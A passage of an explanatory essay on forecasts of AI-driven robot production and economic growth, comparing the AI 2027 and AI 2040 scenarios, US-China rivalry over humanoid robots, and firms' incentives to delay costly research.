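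A million robots a month is also faster than the industrial evidence supports, at least if most of them are humanoids. *AI 2027* has production reach 12 million a year within about six months of the zones' creation, whereas Denain and Rivière's optimistic estimate is 5 to 10 million after three years of strong demand. Their estimate assumes ordinary engineers, so the difference depends on how much faster AI could make building factories and obtaining parts.

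The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, from obstacles to automation, such as the time needed to build factories. If the obstacles to AI progress are weak, AI can become extremely capable before the physical economy changes much. The same blog's *Introducing AI 2027* places superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy by about 2029.

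Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved these dates. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Physical growth continues during the delay. World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement.

Growing 200-fold in ten years means doubling about every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes growth as doubling roughly every year, which would multiply output about a thousandfold over a decade. At either rate, a huge industrial buildout comes before superintelligence, the reverse of the order in *AI 2027*. The same group of forecasters therefore considers both orders possible, depending on what governments decide.

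### How rivalry changes the timing

Between rivals, the date of a payoff matters as well as its size. In the late-start example, the early starter has 2.8 factories in year 3 and the late starter has 2, though the late starter is ahead from year 4. A government that expects a war in year 3 would start building factories at once. If it instead expected the conflict to depend on cyberattacks, it would buy chips, regardless of what robots might earn later.

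Holding back is also hard when a rival might press ahead. Binder says this about growth in general in his interview with Moorhouse, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. The limits on robots in *AI 2040* therefore depend on both governments keeping to the deal.

China and the United States start from different positions. At the 2026 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, more than half the exhibitors of humanoid robots were Chinese, while the American company Nvidia presented AI models and simulation software for robots, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. MERICS suggests that this division of labour could shape the world economy for decades.

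China's government is putting humanoid robots to work before their design is finished. According to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, it launched a programme in June 2026 to move them into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. By the end of the year, it plans to identify more than 100 valuable uses and to be able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025.

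Even if these early robots do little useful work, they would produce training data. China would also have suppliers and factories in place if better control software arrived, whether developed there or abroad. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a similar possibility, that authoritarian states might lose the race to build human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance.

Firms have a stronger reason than governments to let someone else go first. Suppose $10 billion of computing would produce a better robot design, and each of five robot makers would gain $4 billion from it. Together they would gain $20 billion, but a firm that paid for all the research itself would lose $6 billion if the others could copy the result. Each might wait for another to pay, so the better design could arrive late.

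Sharing can make research more productive for the whole industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how improvements that spread between organisations can make AI progress self-amplifying across the field, even if no single organisation could achieve this alone. Firms that hold back on research might still build robots early, because competitors can copy a design more easily than a working factory.
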